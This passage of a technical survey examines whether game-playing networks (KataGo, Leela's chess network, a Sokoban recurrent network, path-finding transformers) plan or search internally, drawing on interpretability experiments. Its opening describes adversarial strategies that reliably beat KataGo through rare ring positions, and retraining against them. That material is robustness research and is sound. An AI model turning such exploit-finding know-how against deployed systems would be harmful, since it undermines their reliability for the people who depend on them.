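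Retraining still made KataGo harder to beat, especially when combined with search. Two other adversaries won 81% and 91% of their games against the nine-round network at 512 visits, but about 5% at 4,096. Another adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, without using rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position kept it from recapturing. This attack also weakened as KataGo searched more.

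Changing the network's design has helped somewhat. Tseng and colleagues cite ResTNet, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer and is more robust on positions with rings, but still vulnerable. They did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so they recommend looking for ways to generate attacks that need less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose weaknesses that self-play does not.

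### How much rare failures matter

The weakness barely affects KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Even if a vulnerable ring appeared in 0.1% of its games and KataGo lost every one of them, its rating would fall by less than one Elo point. In Scientific American, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The large gap between AlphaGo Zero's strength with and without search is better evidence of how much search a network can replace in ordinary positions.

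But positions that are rare in ordinary games can become common when an opponent looks for them. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out that a simple strategy reliably produces these rings, although they seldom appear in games between humans. A program's average results against itself or other normal opponents are therefore a poor guide to its results against someone who knows its weaknesses. Ordinary self-play is also unlikely to remove an error that lowers a program's rating by less than one Elo point, because correcting it would help in so few of the training games.

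## What happens inside Leela's chess network

KataGo's losses show what a network can fail to learn from its search. Several research groups have studied Leela's policy network to see how a network finds good moves in the positions it handles well. Most of these studies examine a version whose policy was trained on the share of visits each move received in searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Like the Hex networks, it therefore had no lines of play to copy.

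The studies find that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, sometimes along more than one line of play. They have not found a selection loop. They also show that the last layers can discard a winning move that earlier layers ranked highest.

The network has 15 layers, numbered from 0 to 14, and stores a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. A move's final score depends only on the numbers stored for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Researchers can therefore test what the network has stored for a particular square and where that information goes.

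### The third move of a combination

In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight by moving it to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead to the mate, information stored on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

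The test puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess. Removing those that a smaller, weaker network could solve, and keeping only those that Leela solved, left about 22,500. In these positions, simple rules of thumb seem to fail and a single line of play is clearly best.

Their first method was activation patching, which copies part of the network's activity from an altered position into its run on the original one. The choice of alteration matters. If it changed an obvious feature of the position, patching would mostly detect simple pattern recognition. A program therefore generated many small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. The measure is the fall in the log-odds of the correct move,

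log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability.

In the knight sacrifice, the altered square matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The same pattern holds on average. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowers the log-odds by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowers the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

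Attention ablation tests the connections between squares by setting chosen attention weights to zero. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), Jenner and colleagues removed only the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. L12H12 thus carries information from a later move back to the one the network has to choose now.

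Other heads seem to compute what a future move would achieve. In 78 of the network's 360 heads, the attention pattern resembles the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers blocked information from the third move's landing square in the heads that match the moving piece. In the example, this would keep the network from using the fact that a rook on h4 attacks the king. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Features of the current position alone can't easily explain this, because the piece is not yet on the landing square.

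The third method, probing, tests whether the network's activity identifies the third move. For each square y, the probe calculates

score(y) = (U · h(y)) · (V · h(t))

where h(y) is the list of numbers stored for y, t is the first move's landing square, and U and V are tables of weights that the probe learns. This is essentially how an attention head compares two squares. After layer 12, the probe picked the third move's landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The selection of puzzles helps to explain the high figure, since each has one best line and Leela had already found its first move.

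Together, the three methods provide good evidence of look-ahead along a single line. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines.

The puzzles also favour one kind of combination. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. Patching the square where the opponent's reply lands also has little effect when it differs from the first move's square. This may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, which also means the experiments provide little evidence about how the network handles an opponent with several good replies.

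### Longer lines

Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh move's landing square better than chance, but with low accuracy, so seven moves appears to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

The effect is strong when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to another square. It is moderate when all three moves land on different squares, and weak when the player recaptures on the square the opponent just moved to. L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in lines that don't.

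This looks more like a set of specialized mechanisms for common tactical patterns than a general procedure for exploring moves. But the same mechanisms seem to respond whether a pattern occurs at moves one to three or three to five, which memorized positions would not explain. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

If the network calculated one move after another, longer lines should also need more layers. Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players and takes a rating as an input, provides some evidence against this. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each attention head in turn at rating settings from 700 to 2500. At higher settings, the heads that mattered were deeper in the network on average. But the shift exceeded that for the best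 other move in the same position by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. The depth at which Maia-3 works therefore seems to depend more on skill and the kind of tactic than on the length of the line. Leela may differ because it was trained on search results instead of human games.

### Two candidate moves at once

Cruz tested whether Leela's network works on more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally likely, at a probability of about one half each. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Attention head L12H12 carried information backwards within each line, but not from one line to the other.

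So the network can look ahead along two lines in the same pass. The switch from B to A doesn't show that it compares them, however, because the probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 1. Suppose that two moves have equal scores and probabilities of 50% each. If patching lowers B's score by 1, the final formula gives A a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 73%

even though nothing in the computation of A has changed.

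*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines the separation between candidate moves in more detail, using the newer Leela network BT4. The researchers trained simpler substitutes for the network's attention and feed-forward steps. The substitutes break each step's activity into features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". To find the features behind a move, the researchers suppressed them one at a time and measured how the move's probability changed. They then took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and calculated the overlap:

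overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of each 100, compared with 0.17% for two random sets. The overlap was only 1.63% when the network strongly favored one move, and 8.39% when it rated the moves almost equally. Moves of the same piece overlapped the most, at 13.7%, as expected when both depend on information about the same starting square.

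The two sets also had little influence on each other. In positions where the network clearly favored one move, suppressing a feature changed later features in the same set by an average of 67.1%, but features in the other move's set by only 1.8%. BT4 therefore processes its candidate moves largely in parallel.

### Looking for a selection loop

These results show that the network has some of the parts of a search. It represents future moves, their consequences affect its choice, and it can process at least two lines of play. It also compares candidate moves in a minimal sense, because the output formula turns their scores into probabilities and the player picks the most probable move. But every network that chooses among options does this, including one that has only memorized patterns. A selection loop would have to use the result of one comparison to decide what to examine next, and then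 compare again.

The network has little room for such a loop, because L12H12 doesn't bring information about the third move to the first move's square until layer 12. That leaves only two layers in which to drop a bad line and calculate another. Faster mechanisms may exist in earlier layers, but nobody has found one that repeats a comparison. The two sets of features in BT4 also influence each other only weakly, which is no evidence that the result for one move redirects the calculation of another. A few shared features could still do some comparing, especially since the sets overlap more when the network is undecided.

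The experiments also provide no evidence that the network compares the opponent's replies. In the small game at the start, the player had to notice that the counterattack was a better answer to the capture than the quiet reply. Jenner and colleagues' puzzles rarely require such a comparison, because the researchers chose positions in which even the weaker network could predict the reply with high probability. Cruz found that probes can read the opponent's moves from the network, but that patching the squares of those moves has no significant direct effect when they are separate from the squares of the player's own moves.

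A mate in one from the study of BT4 is stronger evidence against search inside the network. White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, a pawn capture on g7 35.8%, and a third move 26.1%. The mate doesn't depend on White's own pawn on g2, yet removing that pawn raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that represents the pawn has almost the same effect. The researchers traced the mating move's low probability to features about defence, which shifted probability towards a more conservative move.

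Even the simplest search would try the queen move, find that it was checkmate, and rank it first whether or not there was a pawn on g2. In BT4, the features that support the mate compete with others that are irrelevant to it. Together, the results fit look-ahead along one or more lines, mixed with rules of thumb, better than they fit a full search.

### A mate in two found and then lost

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* follows this competition layer by layer in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Its main tool is the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. The lens switches off everything the later layers would add and passes the result to the policy output. Until about layer 12, its ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking, so the intermediate answers are not just rough versions of the last one.

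In one position, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. The table shows how the probabilities of four queen moves change.

| Read after layer | Capture on f1 | Capture on h2 | Retreat to c8 | Retreat to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
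| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The first row is very unlikely to come from calculating the mate. After one layer, the network favours several queen captures that give check, including the right move but also two that lose the queen. The change at layer 12 is more interesting, because the capture on h2 almost disappears and the winning capture rises to 88.3% in the same layer where L12H12 passes back information about the third move.

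The last two layers then reverse the choice, and the network retreats its queen to c8. According to Stockfish, every alternative to the capture on f1 leaves Black behind by the equivalent of more than four pawns. The network's value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

Some of the look-ahead still affects the output. Removing the one weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The information about the mate still supported the move, but other influences outweighed it.

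### How common forgotten puzzles are

The researchers call a puzzle "forgotten" when the right move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles among the roughly 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using Jenner and colleagues' filters for difficulty and forced replies. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. Similar filters yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Forgotten puzzles also appear in several other Leela networks of different sizes.

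In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The right first move is usually a check or a capture, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaces it with a quiet move that is neither. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

These positions still show signs of look-ahead. Patching the third move's landing square has an unusually large effect, L12H12 still carries information back to the first move, and a probe predicts the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. The paper concludes that look-ahead works normally and that something else overrides its answer.

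The evidence for the presence of look-ahead is strong, but it doesn't show that look-ahead produced every intermediate solution. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the single weight in L12H12 displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other weights. When they removed both the single weight and the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, because the information may travel by other routes. But a simple preference for checks and captures could account for some of the remaining cases, as it does for the first row of the table above.

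### A failure of imitation

A forgotten puzzle could be a case where the network is correctly reproducing the search it was trained on. The network learned to predict a search, not to solve puzzles, and the search might rank a different move first or divide its visits among several moves.

To check this, the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on every forgotten puzzle, with its original settings. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have put nearly all the probability on the solution. The mistake therefore comes from how the network imitates the search rather than from its training target.

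The training objective would also have penalized the mistake heavily. If the search gave all its visits to the capture on f1, the loss would be −log(0.883) = 0.12 for the answer read after layer 12, but −log(0.058) = 2.85 for the network's output. Over all the forgotten puzzles, the average loss against the search's real visit shares is 1.72 at layer 13 and 2.22 at the output.

Training can still produce a last layer that makes the network worse on these positions, because the layer uses the same weights for every position and training minimizes the average loss. On the solved puzzles, the last layer reduces the loss from 1.03 to 0.52. That is about as much as it raises the loss on the forgotten puzzles, and there are almost three times as many solved puzzles. Over both sets together, it lowers the average loss by about 0.23. The sets were sorted by the network's final answer, which partly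 guarantees that the loss falls on one and rises on the other, but the combined average doesn't depend on that sorting. Ordinary games contain fewer winning sacrifices than a puzzle collection, so the last layer's benefit should be clearer there. In a tournament between the layers, the last layer raised the playing strength from 1670 to 2268.

These positions most likely never occurred in training. The network learned a rule that usually predicts the search well, and it applies that rule even in unusual positions where the search would choose a different move. This is a known problem with imitation learning on inputs unlike the training examples, but here the network often computes a better answer one layer earlier.

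Miłosz and colleagues argue that visit shares are a noisy guide for a player without search, but this can't explain these failures, because the search's preference was so clear. Adding puzzles to the training data might help, but when they retrained the BT4 network on puzzles alone, it became weaker in whole games.

### Steering against cautious play

The quiet moves that replace the sacrifices suggest that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, the researchers used scores from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature c, the preference at a given layer is

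Σ π(m) · (c(after m) − c(before))

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. It is the average change in the feature if the program drew its move from that layer's probabilities. Early and middle layers tend to favour threats against the opponent. Later layers give more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

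This correlation doesn't prove that caution causes the mistakes, so the researchers also changed the network's activity directly. They calculated which change would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, averaging over 10,000 ordinary positions. They then shifted the activity at layer 13 in the opposite direction by half its average size. This single adjustment recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose it.

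On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. Adjustments in random directions helped much less.

Part of this gain may come from making the network more aggressive in general, since puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. With the adjustment, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer before, so the adjustment does more than uncover answers that the last layers had suppressed. Among the 31 features compared, those most closely tied to such moves were somewhat better for steering, but the feature for the opponent's threats worked much better than this link would predict.

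Other evidence suggests that much of the override happens in the final layer. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right answer is still present after the last attention step, and only the feed-forward step that follows removes it. Even when the researchers steered the network towards aggression as early as layer 2, about three quarters of the gain in the right move's log-odds arose in the final layer. The early steering seems to have weakened the override more than it strengthened the solution. The study doesn't identify the exact mechanism, and it tested steering in only one network.

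### What a short search recovers

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy chose. This comparison requires a separate pass through the network for each resulting position, so it does not show that one part of the network had already found the win when the policy chose another move. In the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6% in the puzzle position itself, which rises to 75.6% after the right move. In the solved puzzles, the average in the puzzle position is 63.0%.

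This difference gives another test for internal search. If the network searched and found the right move, it should value the current position at about 75.6%, the value after that move. The average of the values after each move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 23.0%. The network's own estimate is 21.6%, close to that average. Its value output therefore seems to predict the result if the policy chose the moves, even though the training games were played with a search that would almost certainly have found the win.

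An external search corrects most of these mistakes quickly. The table shows how often the complete Leela program finds the solution's first move when it takes its policy from either the output or layer 13. Each new position in the search tree is a node, and with one node the program plays the policy's top move.

| Nodes searched | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer-13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer-13 policy |
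|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |

The zero in the first row follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle. With eight nodes, the normal program already solves more than half of the forgotten puzzles. The final layer makes the program need more search on these puzzles because it lowers the probability of the right move. On the solved puzzles, reading the policy from layer 13 reduces accuracy a lot without search but very little after 32 nodes.

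The training search failed to favour the right move in 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In most of those, the value output scored the position after the right move as lost, so the search gave the move few visits. KataGo's search fails in positions with rings for a similar reason.

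## A Sokoban player that learned to plan without a search to copy

Leela's policy network learned from a search, but nobody has found a selection loop inside it. A much smaller network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban learned from rewards alone, with no search to copy. It forms plans dozens of moves long, drops routes that turn out to be blocked, and chooses between competing routes. Researchers understand its planning in more detail than any chess network's.

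### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so the level is lost unless the corner is a target. A push can also block a corridor that the player needs later. Because mistakes are permanent and may not show until many moves later, it helps to work out the consequences of a push in advance.

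Guez and colleagues built their network, called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), from convolutional layers with a memory that carries results from one move to the next. The most-studied version has three layers and runs all three of them three times before each move. With i for the encoded board, s for the contents of the memory and f for the three layers together, each run replaces

s with f(s, i)

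This gives the network nine layers of computation per move, and its unfinished work stays in memory for the next move. By its fifth move it has used 45 layers, while Leela's network uses 15 for each position and starts over every time.

The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step. Training made an action more likely if the rewards that followed were higher than the network had estimated. No program looked ahead at any stage, and the network had no model of the game given to it.

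After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of ordinary levels it had not seen before. Guez and colleagues also tested networks with a planning procedure built into their design. One that simulates future moves solved 84%, and one arranged like a search tree solved 57%. The DRC's performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the usual four.

On the hardest levels, an external search still solved more levels but was much slower. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

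### Walking in circles to gain time

If a network plans, extra time before the first move should help it. Guez and colleagues tested this by making the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board. The DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and investigated why idle steps help. With six idle steps, the network solved 6.9% of medium levels that it had failed without them, and failed 2.2% that it had solved without them. In the newly solved levels, the network without idle steps had typically pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, taking the immediate reward before it had checked whether the push would block something else.

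The same network also delays on its own. Sometimes the player walks in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step carries a 0.1-point penalty and postpones rewards. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level.

Several tests indicate that the circles give the network time to plan. Adding six idle steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the player took the same steps as before for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with the option of standing still at a lower penalty than moving. The lower the penalty, the more often the network stood still, while the total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed roughly constant.

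The network's plans were also worse than usual when a circle began, and they improved faster during circles than at comparable moments in other levels. This is weaker evidence, because poor plans have more room to improve. Some circles are probably accidents.

Extra time could also help a network that makes no plans, for example by letting its rules of thumb converge on an answer. To rule out this explanation, researchers had to find plans inside the network and show that they affect its moves.

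### Plans that change the moves

Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers can train a probe on the numbers stored for a single square. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one to predict which way the next box to leave the square will go, or that no box will leave it. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution of an ordinary training level takes 30 steps.

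The researchers then edited the memory so that the probe read a different direction for a box. On hard levels, the box followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Many failures came from directions that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. Editing the player's own planned path worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% under the looser criterion. The network therefore seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go and to fit the player's steps around that.

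Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran similar tests on another DRC. They built 200 simple levels to test the player's path and 200 to test a box's path. Each level has a short and a long route, and the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern of activity that means "never used" at the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

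| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |

Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 4% to 34% of cases. The edits also changed the rest of the plan, so they did more than force a single step.

Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately probes could read its plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five idle steps at the start. One would expect this correlation if extra time helps by improving the plans. In the trained network, the plans became more accurate each time its layers ran during the idle steps.

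The network also planned on boards unlike any in its training. It connected boxes to targets on boards without a player. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network found another route. These are individual examples, many on handmade levels, so they show that the network can plan in these cases, but not how reliably.

AI systems have since repeated part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. The agents had no access to the web or the published results. On average, they recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' main findings. They were good at finding plans with probes but missed that the network plans from both ends of a route at once.

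### How a plan takes shape

Probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network constructs it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains much of this construction by analyzing the weights of the network Taufeeque and colleagues had trained.

The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent planned paths. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Clearing these channels' memory from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference.

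A plan takes shape as follows:

1. The network marks the first pieces of a path next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
3. Targets and obstacles add negative values that stop the path from growing past them.
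4. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative value spreads back along it and erases the last part, which lets another branch grow.
5. If two paths for a box lead in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.
6. Other channels work out the player's path from the boxes' paths and pass on the next step.

The fourth item is a form of backtracking. In one 20×20 level, a path growing backwards from the target continues straight through a junction, turns and runs into a wall. The negative value at the wall weakens the path back to the junction. A different branch then grows from there and meets the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

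They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at points where a planned path was fading next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for moves more than about ten steps away. The rate was 48.9% in channels for nearer moves, probably because negative values there are also involved in other processes, such as the competition between paths.

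The separate channels for distant moves let the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. If both moves were in the same set of competing channels, one would erase the other, so the network keeps the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it once the first box has passed.

The researchers tested the competition between paths on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

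The network usually picks the shorter route because that route is completed first, not because the network measures length. If both ends of a path grow by one square per round, a 7-square route closes after four rounds and a 13-square route after seven. The researchers removed this advantage by placing partly finished routes of both lengths in the network's memory. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the 13-square route, whose signal was stronger when it reached the target. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one.

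The same main components appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. In the original network, the competition between paths was in place after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training.

Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers fix a failure. Taufeeque and colleagues had found that the network couldn't solve long zigzag levels of 16×16 squares or more, however much time it had. The later study found that the signal for a path fades with distance, because the weights are only strong enough for the 10×10 boards used in training. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25. Larger increases could make its plans unstable.

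### How much of a search the network contains

The table compares this mechanism with the three parts of a search.

| Part | What researchers have found | What they have not found |
|---|---|---|
| World model: partial | Weights that represent how a push moves a box, and signals that rule out moves into obstacles | A representation of the whole board after a series of pushes |
| Evaluator: partial | Path strength, which targets raise and dead ends lower | A score for a complete solution, or a direct measure of its length |
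| Selection loop: present for single routes | Competition between paths, and pruning that lets a new path grow | A mechanism that compares whole solutions or decides the order of the boxes |

The world model may be more complete than the table suggests. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network first planned to push a box into a corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box and its target. The network then switched to a longer route. To avoid that mistake, it has to account for where the player can still walk, and nobody has explained how it does so.

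The evaluator is cruder than the one in an AlphaZero-style search. Path strength mostly reflects whether a route connects a box to a target, but it also depends on irrelevant details, because the weights slightly favour some directions over others. Small changes to an obstacle or to the player's position sometimes change the plan for no apparent reason.

The DRC differs most clearly from Leela's network in its selection loop. Leela's network can develop two lines of play side by side, but there is little sign that the result of one redirects the other. In the DRC, two paths can compete, and the failure of one allows the other to grow. The network repeats this process using the same weights.

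Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they had found no plans represented side by side and no separate value for each plan. The later study found competing paths in the same network, which removes the first objection. The second remains in part, because path strength only roughly measures a path's value. The network probably does a limited search over routes for individual boxes and uses rules of thumb for everything else. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, with path strength as its learned value function.

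### Recurrence, the task and the missing teacher

The DRC differs from the distilled chess networks in at least three ways that might explain its selection loop. It is recurrent, so it can continue a calculation from one move to the next. It also plays a different kind of game and had no teacher to imitate.

Researchers have tested recurrence most thoroughly, and planning doesn't seem to depend on it. Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block network without any memory. Its plans for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the player up to about the sixteenth. Editing these plans changed its route. Taufeeque and colleagues trained another memoryless network, which represented box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. But it had to rebuild its plan before every move, so the plan didn't improve over time. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, while their DRC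 solved 76.6%.

Recurrence alone isn't enough either. Guez and colleagues tested a recurrent network whose memory was a plain list of numbers instead of a grid. It solved only 74% of ordinary levels, and a network of this type gained nothing from idle steps. The repeated runs within each move don't seem essential, because a DRC with nine layers and a single run per move still solved 5.3% more medium levels after five idle steps. Recurrence helps a network use extra time, but nobody has checked whether the memoryless networks also choose between competing routes.

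The task probably matters too, because a Sokoban plan is a path across neighbouring squares, which convolution can extend one square at a time. Sokoban also has no opponent, so the network never has to find the best reply to its plan. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on a version of Pac-Man and found some signs of planning, such as information about which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. These results are preliminary, and that game also takes place on a grid.

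The absence of a teacher is the least tested explanation. It is plausible because training on rewards penalizes a push that loses the level, while imitation penalizes any departure from the teacher's move, even a harmless one. Guez and colleagues trained some DRCs to imitate an expert, and the larger network again generalized better than the smaller one. But they measured only how well the networks predicted the expert's moves and did not look inside them for plans.

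A direct test would be to train two identical DRCs on the same levels, one on rewards and one on the moves chosen by a search, and compare their internal mechanisms. None of these studies did that, and the transformers trained on written records of Sokoban searches differ from the DRC in both architecture and the form of their answers. The DRC shows that a network can develop a simple selection loop without a search to copy. We can't conclude that having a search to copy prevents such a loop, because Leela's network, which was trained to copy a search, also has a different architecture and plays a different game.

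## Transformers trained on a search's answers and on its steps

Leela's policy network learned only from visit shares. A transformer that writes text can also learn from a written record of the lines the search examined, including the dead ends. After this training, the model writes a similar record before it answers.

A model trained only on a search's answers has to work out the answer inside the network before it writes anything. A model trained on the search's steps still searches, but it writes the search out as text. It runs once for every token (a word, number or symbol) and reads everything it has written so far, so it can carry out a long calculation even though each pass through the network is short. This takes far more computation per decision than answering directly.

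### The limits of a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. The proof even allows the precision of the network's internal numbers to grow slowly with the length of the input, whereas real networks have fixed precision.

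Giving a transformer blank tokens as working space doesn't lift this limit. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if they receive enough of these tokens. The tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Writing out steps does allow more sequential computation, because each pass starts from the result of the last one. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound doesn't cover a model that reads its own output.

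Chess generalized to boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Such problems provably take more than polynomial time. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, all of which can be solved in polynomial time, so it cannot find the perfect move on boards of every size.

This conclusion requires no unproven assumption, unlike several other limits that Merrill and Sabharwal discuss. For example, transformers cannot solve every system of linear equations exactly in one pass if TC0 is smaller than the class P of polynomial-time problems, but nobody has proved that it is. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that proving a problem lies outside TC0 would immediately establish a limit for transformers.

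The chess result has little bearing on distillation because it also applies to the teacher. A program that runs 800 simulations per move takes only polynomial time, so it can't play perfectly on boards of every size either. Nor can a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps.

It has even less bearing on the ordinary 8×8 board. Circuit classes describe how the required resources grow with the input, but this board has a fixed size and a finite number of positions. A finite table, though impossibly large, could therefore hold the best move for each position. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their bounds apply only to sufficiently long inputs. Finding out how much a network of practical size can learn requires experiments, such as the test in which small chess networks stopped improving somewhere between 8 and 16 layers. Graph problems allow a more exact test, because researchers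 know how many steps each problem requires.

### Finding a path through a graph

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The network received the connections in random order, along with the root and a goal at the end of one branch. It had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per pass. The training data contained finished paths but no record of a search. After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

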